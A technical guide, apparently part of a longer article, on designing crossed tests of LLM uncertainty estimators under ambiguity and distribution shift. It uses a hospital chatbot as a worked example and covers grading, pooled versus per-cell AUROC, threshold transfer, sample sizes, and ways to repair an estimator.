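Right-or-wrong grading needs a list of every valid answer, including synonyms, and a specialist should check the list. A p* also needs a share for each answer, and the four main sources of these shares measure different things.

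Corpus counts measure how often text states a fact. Tomov and colleagues defend them as a record of what a model could learn. This argument is weakest for the unfamiliar half of a crossed test, because little-known subjects have small, noisy counts and events after the date of the corpus have none. Tomov and colleagues dropped every question that had a valid answer without support in the corpus. Doing the same here would remove many of the questions most important to the test.

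Asking many people to label each item works well when the question calls for judgment. According to a growing literature cited in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), reducing repeated judgments to a majority label can discard meaningful structure. The test set should therefore keep every label. GoEmotions does this for 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators sorted by emotion (*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, 2026). *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying to be, compares each model's distribution directly with the annotators'.

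People may disagree on factual questions because they do not know the answer. If general annotators label questions about glaucoma, their ignorance shows up in p* as ambiguity, more so in the new specialty than in a well-known one. Specialists reduce this problem but are expensive, and small panels miss answers. An answer that 10 percent of specialists would give has a 59 percent chance of not appearing among five labels and a 12 percent chance among twenty. Labels from another model cost less, but *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that they risk passing on synthetic biases. If the labeling model had the same gaps as the model under test, the tested model's errors would look correct.

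Surveys offer many more respondents and measure what people believe or do. Survey shares are the right reference when the question is about the respondents, as when the pharmacist asks how doctors prescribe. They are not the probability that a belief is true, since a false claim doesn't have a 30 percent chance of being true because 30 percent of respondents believe it. Survey data also don't automatically supply a p*. Tomov and colleagues note that FolkTexts, an ambiguous question set based on survey responses, lacks one.

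Synthetic tasks have exact odds, so p* is known. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) tests models on 480 dice events. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds data tables for 49 true probabilities, puts them in the prompt in five shuffled orders, and averages the results. The model's p still depends on how it is measured. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave "heads" a probability of almost exactly 1 in a coin-flip task, although follow-up conversations suggested that they could reason correctly about the odds. Estimating p from sampled answers would give these models a very high epistemic uncertainty, while using their stated probabilities might give them none. Results on dice are also weak evidence of how a model handles questions about medicines,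 so synthetic tasks are most useful for checking that an estimator and the scoring code work correctly.

The choice of source can create errors by itself. Suppose specialists' first choices split 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 among three drug classes, while encyclopedia mentions split 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. A model that matches the specialists exactly has an error of zero against their choices and 0.20 against the encyclopedia. If the familiar cells used one source and the unfamiliar cells the other, this difference would look like an effect of shift.

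### Grade the answers

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automated graders, only 14 compared them with human judgment. Ilia and Aziz then had people grade answers from four small models to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, and measured how seven uncertainty estimators performed when automated graders replaced the human ones.

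Grading errors lowered the scores of the best estimators the most. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, P(True) was the best estimator for Llama 3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.79 under human grading. On average, its AUROC fell by 0.06 with good graders and by 0.37 with poor ones. The worst estimator, predictive entropy, had an AUROC of 0.52, which rose by 0.03 with good graders and by 0.10 with poor ones.

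The effect of grading errors on AUROC depends on which answers the grader gets wrong. Suppose three right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three wrong ones have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so AUROC is 1. If the grader marks the answer at 0.1 as wrong, AUROC falls to 0.75. If it instead marks the answer at 0.3 as wrong, AUROC stays at 1, although the grader is right on five of the six answers in both cases. This is why Ilia and Aziz found that the estimators' ranking could differ quite a lot between graders of similar quality. They recommend having people grade a small sample and checking whether the estimators rank in the same order under those grades as under the grader's.

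In a crossed test, the sample used to check an automated grader should include every combination of ambiguity and shift. The grader may do well on familiar questions but poorly on a new subject, or it may reject valid alternatives to the reference answer. People also find ambiguous questions harder to grade. Two annotators' agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions.

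Wang and colleagues' results on ALCUNA show how much can depend on the grader. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio under grading by humans and by two language models, Gemma and Vicuna.

| Estimator | People | Gemma | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.658 | −0.103 | −0.647 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.647 | 0.313 | −0.499 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.542 | 0.315 | −0.202 |
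| Sequence probability | 0.512 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| P(True) | 0.334 | −0.032 | −0.752 |

Semantic entropy ranks third of twelve estimators when people grade the answers but ninth when Vicuna grades them, with a ratio far worse than random order. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma because its grades were close to human ones, but on ALCUNA even Gemma's grades reverse the sign for three of these five estimators.

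Several causes are possible. People graded only a sample of 600 answers, so the questions differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's grades on the familiar datasets may be unusual because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the same family as the model that wrote the answers. The graders also had to judge similarity to the recorded answer, and the prompt has no rule for "I don't know", so they may have treated refusals differently.

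A refusal is right when nobody could answer the question but merely cautious when the answer is well known, so it is safest to record right answers, wrong answers, refusals and clarifying questions as four separate labels. A team can then change how it counts refusals without regrading everything.

### A worked design: diabetes and glaucoma

For the hospital chatbot, one set of matched questions might look like this:

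| Form | Diabetes (familiar) | Glaucoma (new) | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Which class of diabetes drug does sitagliptin belong to? | Which class of glaucoma drug does timolol belong to? | DPP-4 inhibitors; beta blockers |
| Multi-answer | Name one class of diabetes drug. | Name one class of glaucoma drug. | Any class on the specialists' list |
| Underspecified | Which class of diabetes drug does that medicine belong to? | Which class of glaucoma drug does that medicine belong to? | A question about which medicine the user means |

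Every direct answer is the name of a drug class, so length and format stay similar. Difficulty still needs to be checked, because beta blockers also treat heart disease, and the timolol question may therefore be easier than expected for a question from the new specialty. The team could use latanoprost instead, but the answer, "prostaglandin analogues", would be longer.

The multi-answer pair may not match either. If the specialists list nine classes for diabetes and six for glaucoma, a model that splits its probability equally among the listed classes will have an entropy of 2.20 for diabetes and 1.79 for glaucoma. Someone might mistake the lower entropy for overconfidence in the new specialty. The team can pair the glaucoma question with another diabetes question that has six valid answers.

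For the pharmacist, the team would ask 20 diabetes specialists and 20 eye specialists which class of drug a doctor would prescribe first to a newly diagnosed patient in their field. Suppose 19 of the diabetes specialists agree, while the eye specialists split 12, 5 and 3 among three classes. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.94, so the two questions belong at different levels of ambiguity even though their wording is the same. The team should assign levels after collecting the specialists' answers, then add questions until each level has enough in both specialties.

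One set has one question for each of the six cells. The full test needs many sets. These should also cover symptoms, causes and diagnostic tests, so that the results do not depend on drug classes alone. Specialists then grade a sample from all six cells, and the team compares their grades with the automated ones.

Timolol almost certainly appears in the model's training data, so this design mainly tests whether the threshold transfers. To test missing knowledge, the team could add a third column about drugs approved after the model's training. The single-answer question needs only a new drug name. "Name one class of glaucoma drug" needs rewriting, because the older classes are still valid and the model could answer from its training data. It would have to become "Name one glaucoma drug approved since" a date after the model's training, and at least two drugs would have to qualify.

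## Scoring the test and deciding whether to use the estimator

A single AUROC for the whole test is the simplest way to summarize the answers the hospital's team has graded, but it can make a useless uncertainty score look good or hide the value of a good one.

### What pooling does to AUROC

Suppose a familiar set has 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the estimator gives every answer a score of 0.2. A shifted set has 100 answers, 60 of them wrong, and every answer gets 0.8. Within each set all the scores are equal, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score is no help in finding errors. Pooling the sets gives 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones, or 9,100 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 5,400 of them (60 × 90), and another 3,300 are ties, which count as half:

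(5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100 = 0.77

The estimator has only detected which set each answer came from. That has some value if users send both kinds of question, because the system could pass all the shifted ones to a person. If every question is shifted, as it would be in the eye clinic, the score is useless.

Pooling can also hide a score that works. In the next table the error counts are the same, but the familiar questions have several right answers, which tends to raise uncertainty scores. On the unfamiliar questions, the model is confident even when it is wrong.

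| Set | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, multi-answer | 90, all scored 0.6 | 10, all scored 0.8 | 1 |
| Shifted, single-answer | 40, all scored 0.1 | 60, all scored 0.3 | 1 |
| Pooled | 130 | 70 | 0.41 |

The estimator separates right from wrong answers perfectly within the familiar questions and within the shifted ones, but its AUROC on the two sets combined is worse than guessing. A team that saw only the combined AUROC would discard the estimator, when all it needs is a separate threshold for each set, 0.7 for the familiar questions and 0.2 for the shifted ones.

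Both results follow from a formula in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which applies it to answers from the same question or different questions:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N counts the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and A is the share of those pairs in the correct order. In both examples above, 5,800 of the 9,100 pairs compare answers from different sets. When each group is a single question, nearly all pairs compare answers from different groups. In that paper's reasoning experiments, 99 percent of pairs did, and one score had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but only 0.58 among answers to the same question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, a predictor that used only each task's difficulty and nothing about the current attempt. Its AUROC was 0.945 pooled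 and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

Pooling can also change which estimator looks best. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 uncertainty scores on about 11,000 answers from four tasks. In the half of the data kept for confirmation, one estimator had the higher AUROC in every task in 239 of the 595 possible pairs. In 66 of those 239, the same estimator had the lower AUROC for at least one mix of the tasks. For example, sequence probability beat the degree-matrix score in all four tasks but lost by 0.08 AUROC in one mix. How often this happens depends on how the answers are graded. Of 62 reversals found in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in the confirmation half under all three grading methods.

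Pooled AUROC is still the right measure if one threshold will be used for all the questions and the test has the same mix of questions as the intended use. A team should therefore report AUROC for every cell, and add a pooled figure only for a mix that it expects and has written down in advance. If the system must also choose among several answers to the same question, the test needs several graded answers per question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that with only one answer per question, AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same question.

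### Matching the metric to the question

| What the team wants to know | Metric | What the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do wrong answers get higher scores than right ones? | AUROC or PRR in each cell | Where to put the threshold |
| Are answers given with 70 percent confidence right 70 percent of the time? | Calibration error | Whether confidence separates right from wrong |
| How many questions will the system answer? | Share answered at the threshold | Whether the answers are right |
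| How often is an answer that users see wrong? | Error rate at the threshold | How many good answers the system withholds |
| How close are the model's probabilities to p*, and does the score show it? | Concordance between the score and KL(p* \|\| p) | Whether one particular answer is acceptable |

Papers on selective answering use "coverage" to mean the share of questions answered, which is different from the coverage of a conformal set. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a particular application by its error rate at a fixed threshold, and comparing methods in general with a metric that covers all thresholds. It also separates two error rates. If a system answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, its selective risk is 5/50, or 10 percent, and its generalized risk is 5/100, or 5 percent.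 A nurse reading an answer needs the selective risk, while a hospital predicting its number of incidents needs the generalized risk.

The most common metric across thresholds, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages selective risk, so it gives heavy weight to errors among the most confident answers. With 100 answers, an error at the most confident position adds about seven times as much to the metric as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalized risk instead, which makes the first error add only about twice as much as the second. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of their six image datasets.

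Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several metrics under several conditions, because good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behavior under shift.

If the grader accepts every valid answer, as in the *Frozen* example, AUROC has no errors to rank, so it cannot help users who need the probabilities. Suppose one model matches the eye specialists' split of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 exactly, while another gives the first drug class 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Measured against p*, the first model has an error of zero and the second an error of 0.92. But the first has a semantic entropy of 0.94 and the second 0.11, so choosing the model with the lower semantic entropy would select the second, less accurate one.

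For the pharmacist's questions, the team should compute concordance with KL(p* || p) in every cell, including the single-answer ones. If it used AUROC for the clear questions and concordance for the ambiguous ones, a difference caused by the change of metric would look like an effect of ambiguity.

### Measuring whether ambiguity and shift compound each other

The interaction contrast compares the cell that has both conditions with what the other three cells predict:

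contrast = both − ambiguity only − shift only + neither

Suppose an estimator has these AUROCs:

| | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Multi-answer | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The contrast is 0.45 − 0.62 − 0.75 + 0.85 = −0.07. Ambiguity alone lowers AUROC by 0.23 and shift alone lowers it by 0.10. If the losses added up, the estimator would score 0.52 on ambiguous questions under shift. It scores 0.45, so adding the losses from separate tests would overestimate its AUROC by 0.07.

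This conclusion depends partly on the scale. AUROC cannot rise above 1, so equal steps at different levels may not represent equal changes in performance. If we add the losses in log-odds, log(A/(1 − A)), the predicted AUROC is 0.46, close to the observed 0.45, and the interaction nearly disappears. An AUROC of 0.45 is poor on either scale, but the claim that ambiguity and shift make each other worse is less certain.

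A contrast also combines the sampling errors of four AUROCs. For a score that is close to guessing, the standard error of AUROC is about

SE = √((w + r + 1) / (12wr))

where w is the number of wrong answers and r the number of right ones. With 200 questions per cell and 30 percent wrong, this is √(201/(12 × 60 × 140)), or 0.045. Four independent cells double it to 0.09, which gives the contrast a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.11. The test therefore can't show whether there is any interaction.

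The team would need about 1,300 questions per cell to reduce the contrast's standard error to 0.035, half the size of the effect. This estimate is slightly cautious because high AUROCs have smaller standard errors. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which allows for this, gives a standard error of 0.08 for the contrast above and a requirement of about 1,100 questions per cell. But even with 1,300, the team would detect a true contrast of −0.07 only about half the time. It would need about 2,550 per cell for an 80 percent chance.

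The number of wrong answers matters as much as the number of questions. If a very accurate model answered 30 of 500 questions wrong, the same formula would give a standard error of 0.054, which is larger than for 200 questions with 60 errors. A model this accurate therefore has to be tested on more questions.

The three forms of a matched question share a subject, so their results are not independent. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) has a similar problem because some patients belong to more than one group. It resamples each patient's records together to estimate the uncertainty of an AUROC difference. For the hospital's test, the team would resample whole sets of matched questions.

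The same paper treats two methods as equivalent only if the entire 95 percent interval of their difference lies within ±0.03. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small. To show by this standard that ambiguity and shift do not interact, the team would need about 6,800 questions per cell, even if the measured contrast were exactly zero.

Most teams don't need that precision, because the decision to deploy depends on performance in each cell. The contrast shows whether separate tests of ambiguity and shift could replace a crossed one. With 200 questions, the AUROC of 0.45 has an interval of about 0.36 to 0.54, which is narrow enough to conclude that the score is almost useless in that cell.

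### Testing whether the threshold transfers

An estimator can rank answers well in every cell and still fail in use, because the right threshold differs between cells. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share those thresholds caught on TriviaQA. The table shows the average gap between the intended and measured shares for Llama-3-8B. A gap of 0.10 could mean a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of errors caught 70 or 90 percent.

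| Estimator | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) have the same gap when the threshold comes from TriviaQA itself, but P(True) has a gap more than three times as large when the threshold comes from mathematics problems. Results also differ between models. On GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy thresholds were slightly more accurate when they came from the other two datasets.

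A threshold can fail when only the mix of questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set thresholds to keep errors below 10 percent on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. When hard questions made up half the test, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when the mix did not change. The average error rate was 9.9 percent, so many of these breaches were small. Changing the prompt raised the error rate more. When the new prompt asked for explicit reasoning, 20.3 percent of the answers accepted under the old threshold were wrong. Setting the threshold with the new prompt reduced this to 6.7 percent.

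The hospital's team sets the threshold on familiar single-answer questions, then applies it unchanged to new questions in every cell. Suppose each cell has 200 questions, at most 10 percent of the answers that users see may be wrong, and the results are as follows.

| Cell | Answers shown | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, single-answer | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Familiar, multi-answer | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 9% |
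| New specialty, single-answer | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | 16% |
| New specialty, multi-answer | 110 | 30 | 27.3% | 38% |
| All four | 450 | 45 | 10.0% | |

The overall error rate is exactly at the limit, but the system fails badly on multi-answer questions in the new specialty. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* defines the worst-group excess risk as the largest amount by which any group exceeds the limit. Here it is 17.3 percentage points.

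Reporting the worst cell's error rate at a fixed threshold gives an upper bound for any mix of questions, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the cells. If every cell is within the limit, no change in the mix can push the system over it. The worst cell's AUROC gives no such bound, as the pooling examples show.

The upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed. Each bound has a 1.25 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the four is too low is at most 5 percent. By this standard, the new specialty's single-answer questions neither pass nor clearly fail. If their error rate stayed at 8 percent, bringing the bound below 10 percent would take about 1,200 shown answers, or 2,400 questions. Even a cell with no errors would need 42 shown answers.

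The table should include the number of answers shown, because a system can meet any error limit by refusing to answer. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds on two models that choose from a list of options, in nine shifted settings with three training runs each. The full method never exceeded a 5 percent error limit on shifted questions, but it answered none of them with the smaller model and 1.4 percent with the larger one, so the paper calls the result vacuous.

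With a 10 percent limit, the systems answered more questions, and the choice of score affected how often they exceeded the limit. For the smaller model, a threshold on the probability of the most likely option exceeded it in 15 of 27 tests. A score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two exceeded it in 5, with the threshold set by the same procedure. For the larger model, the counts were 5 and 3. The training runs shared the same test questions, so the 27 results are not independent.

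For an underspecified question, every direct answer is an error, so the team should report how many direct answers get past the threshold. If 120 of 200 do, the score misses 60 percent of the cases in which the system should have asked for clarification. For the pharmacist's questions, the team can count a distribution as wrong if KL(p* || p) exceeds a set limit, such as 0.2.

### A decision rule

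The team should fix three things before it sees any results: the highest acceptable error rate, the smallest share of questions worth answering, and the cells that real use will include. It should also check that the error rate among shown answers is lower than among all answers. Otherwise the model may be passing because it is accurate, with no help from the uncertainty score. The results then lead to one of four decisions:

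- Use the estimator if, in every cell that real use will include, the upper bound is within the error limit and the system answers enough questions.
- Use it within limits if some cells fail but the system can recognize their questions without relying on the score. The hospital knows which department a question comes from, so it could keep the chatbot for diabetes and leave out the eye clinic.
- Use it only with a second signal if questions from the failing cells arrive unlabelled and another score can pick them out. The team must then test the two scores together, as one system, in every cell.
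- Reject it if a failing cell is unavoidable and no second signal helps, or if a threshold strict enough to meet the limit leaves too few answers.

A cell with an unclear result, such as single-answer questions in the new specialty, should count as a failure until the team has tested more questions.

In the hospital example, suppose the smallest acceptable share is 40 percent. Both diabetes cells pass, although the system answers only 45 percent of the multi-answer questions. It probably withholds many good answers there, because valid alternatives raise the score. Neither eye-clinic cell passes, so the hospital uses the estimator only for diabetes.

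The evidence for adding a second signal is mixed, so the combination needs its own test. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each input was from familiar data, and this distance alone ranked errors at about chance level. When they added it to the learned score, the number of broken limits over three error targets rose from 9 to 19 for the larger model. Using the distance only to choose between thresholds avoided this harm but changed the results little.

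Sometimes no threshold can make an estimator reliable enough to use. On customers' banking requests and financial news from Twitter, even the most confident 5 percent of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, so a stricter threshold would only have reduced the number of answers.

### Shifts outside the test

A pass applies only to the kinds of question in the test. If every cell meets the error limit, the mix of cells can change safely as long as the questions within each cell stay the same. If the eye clinic starts asking about a new class of drug, the error rate measured for its cell may no longer hold. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from calibration, so for those they can only report how often the system exceeded its limit in the settings they tried.

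Passing a test on one shift is also weak evidence that an estimator will handle another. Bakman and colleagues changed their prompts in several ways without changing the right answers. Typing errors and earlier conversation in the prompt had little effect on most of the 19 estimators. But when the prompt told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, many estimators became worse at ranking errors, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. A team that tested only typing errors could wrongly conclude that these estimators were robust to changes in the prompt.

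The team should therefore record in its approval the model version, prompt, settings and question types it tested. If any of these changes, the team should repeat the threshold test before relying on the score again.

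## Repairing an estimator that fails

If an estimator fails on questions that are unavoidable in real use, a better formula for the same probabilities is unlikely to help. Tomov and colleagues proved that when a question may have several right answers, a score computed only from the model's probabilities p has the same value whether p is perfect or badly wrong. A repair therefore needs information from another source, such as a rewritten question, a second model or extra answers from people. The choice of source largely determines which failures the repair can fix.

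### Clarifying the question several ways

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one language model write several clarified versions of a question and another answer each version repeatedly. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

entropy of pooled answers = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy within each clarification

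This is the formula for ensembles, with clarifications in place of models. In an ensemble, disagreement between models suggests missing knowledge, but here disagreement between clarifications suggests that the question is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks "Who is the president of this country?" and the two clarifications name France and the United States. If the model always gives one name for France and another for the United States, the first part is log 2, or 0.69, and the second is zero. If it gives each of those names half the time for both countries, the first part is zero and the second is 0.69, although the pooled entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

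In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested the method on newer models and also replaced its hard groups of answers with graded similarity. They divide the n × n table of similarities between answers by n and compute the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated, 0.56 if s = 0.5, and zero if they are identical.

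The table shows the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, on samples of 200 questions from AmbigQA.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | Phi-4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.461 |
| Clarifications, grouped answers | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.595 |
| Clarifications, graded similarity | not tested | 0.692 | 0.604 |
| Clarifications written by the dataset's annotators | 0.898 | not tested | not tested |

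The method separates the two kinds of question well when people write the clarifications, so its main weakness is the model that otherwise writes them. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, graded similarity reached about 0.86 on both newer models.

Both papers also predict errors, but from the total uncertainty. On TriviaQA with Phi-4, Walha and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.919 for graded similarity, 0.895 for the original method and 0.847 for semantic entropy. The clarification methods could use up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten, so some of the gain may come from the extra answers. Neither paper shows that the uncertainty left after clarification ranks errors well on ambiguous questions, as a repaired estimator would need to.

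A chatbot also has to choose which part of an ambiguous question to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the ambiguity among the question's phrases. Each phrase's share is the drop in entropy from clarifying it, averaged over all possible orders of clarifying the phrases. For example, if there are two unclear phrases, and clarifying the first lowers the entropy by 0.2 before the second is clarified and by 0.4 afterward, the first phrase's share is 0.3. The shares add up to the ambiguity estimate of Hou and colleagues, and the phrase with the largest share is the natural one to ask about.

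All these methods treat ambiguity as something a clarification can remove. "Name one of the four Beatles" is already clear, so they would attribute all of its entropy of 1.39 to missing knowledge. When the data have shifted, a model may have read about only one of two politicians with the same name, and then it can't write a clarification for the other. And if the answering model repeats an outdated fact under every clarification, both parts of the score are zero.

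### Prompting again and asking other models

Iterative prompting, a method by Yadkori and colleagues, asks a question and then asks it again with the first answer in the prompt. The idea is that an earlier answer should not affect the next one if the model already has the knowledge it needs. The score is the mutual information between successive answers:

MI = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))]

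The score is zero if the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If a model splits evenly between two names but always repeats the one in the prompt, it is log 2.

Iterative prompting gives weak results, even on questions with several right answers, which it should suit. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained small networks to predict the errors of Qwen3-14B from one score at a time. On AmbigQA, iterative prompting had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.014, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where most questions are clear, the figures were 0.204 and 0.641, so ambiguity can't be the only problem. The method may also do poorly because ordinary training teaches a model to copy from its prompt for many reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Under shift, it also misses any error that the model repeats regardless of what the prompt contains.

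Other models trained on different text can reveal such errors. Varying a single model's prompt is a poor substitute. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as an ensemble. The average estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

Even disagreement between separate models is hard to interpret when a question has several right answers. Comparing models is therefore most useful when the questions are clear but the subject is new, and it helps only if the models don't all have the same gap.

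### Adding an ambiguity classifier

Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. Two small networks turn uncertainty scores into predictions of error, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and the system blends them:

predicted error = (1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions

A simpler version uses one network and adjusts its prediction by a multiple of *a*. The best AUROC on TriviaQA across the models and settings tested was 0.904. The next table gives the prediction rejection ratio of the blended version for Qwen3-14B, using either the classifier's estimate or the dataset's ambiguity labels.

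| Dataset and scores | No ambiguity signal | Classifier's estimate | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The classifier often helps more than the labels it was trained to predict, although its AUROC for ambiguity is only about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another explanation is that the classifier's inputs include other uncertainty scores, so its output contains information about errors that a single score lacks. This would explain why iterative prompting improves so much with the classifier and not at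 all with the labels, and why the gain nearly disappears when the error predictor already has all six scores.

In one example, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could mean 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted chance of error was 73.8 percent with semantic entropy alone and 0.0 percent with the ambiguity adjustment. But the classifier gave this question an ambiguity score of only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole drop in predicted error.

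The gains are much larger on NCQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where the dataset's labels raise the ratio above 0.94 for every score. But the grader accepts both "yes" and "no" for ambiguous questions here, so the "ambiguous" label reveals that the answer will count as right.

A team can still use the method to improve a single weak score if it has questions with ambiguity labels. The published figures for AmbigQA and TriviaQA may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results. They also did not train on one dataset and test on another. The classifier and the error predictors both learn from labelled questions, so they probably lose accuracy on a new subject, as other trained probes do.

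### Comparing the model with a better one

A developer can train a probe on a small model's hidden states to predict where a larger model would be more confident. If the small model is uncertain about the next word after "The capital of Australia is" and the larger one is not, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. After "the cat sat on the", both models are uncertain because many words fit. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues in which linear probes predicted confidence token by token and worked best on middle layers.

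This idea addresses ambiguity directly by using the larger model as a rough substitute for p*. But it inherits the larger model's mistakes, and both models may assign high probability to the same outdated fact. The probe also has to detect gaps in subjects absent from its training set. Its target is the next token, so a choice between two wordings can look like a choice between two answers.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use an imagined better model, which has the same weights but a perfect prompt. They start from CE = H + KL and show that the epistemic part for each token is limited by the distance between the two models' last hidden states:

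KL ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

Here h is the real model's hidden state, h* is the ideal model's, and W is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. Nobody can observe h*, so the researchers guess that the differences that matter most when a model answers from a supplied document are in reliance on the document, comprehension of it, and honesty. To find the direction for reliance, for example, they compare hidden states under the instructions "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge". A weighted sum of the three directions gives the score, so training fits only three weights.

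With 256 labelled answers from Llama 3.1-8B to questions about scientific papers, this score had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.649, compared with 0.599 for an ordinary hidden-state probe and 0.477 for perplexity. Its performance also dropped less than the ordinary probe's when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, which makes it one of the more promising repairs for a probe that fails under shift. However, the inequality only sets an upper limit, so a large gap between hidden states doesn't prove a large error. The experiments also didn't vary the number of right answers, so it is unclear whether the score would flag valid alternatives.

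### Reporting distance and entropy separately

A system can report how unfamiliar a question is separately from the entropy of its answers, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does for images. If the question is unfamiliar, the system looks up the answer or passes the question to a person, whatever the entropy. If the question is familiar but the entropy is high, the system checks for unclear wording or several acceptable answers.

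Most of the evidence for this repair comes from images. The repair should handle ambiguity as long as the two numbers stay separate, but it doesn't detect familiar questions whose answers have changed.

A check as simple as counting tokens can also serve as a distance score. Bakman and colleagues found that their method did badly with Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, scoring 0.385 against 0.430 for perplexity. They suggest that the stories were too long for the model, since 13.3 percent of the inputs exceeded its limit of 32,000 tokens. A system could flag those inputs by their token count.

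### Fine-tuning along ambiguity directions

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) change the model itself. They collected 907 training pairs, each with an ambiguous sentence and a rewrite that has one meaning, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they subtracted the average hidden state of the clear sentences from that of the ambiguous ones to get a direction.

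Adding such a direction to the hidden states while the model runs makes it more likely to call a question ambiguous, sometimes incorrectly. When the researchers did this and asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model invented a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965.

Their main method, DART, uses the directions during fine-tuning. The loss for each training question is

(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × ‖change in hidden state outside the ambiguity directions‖²

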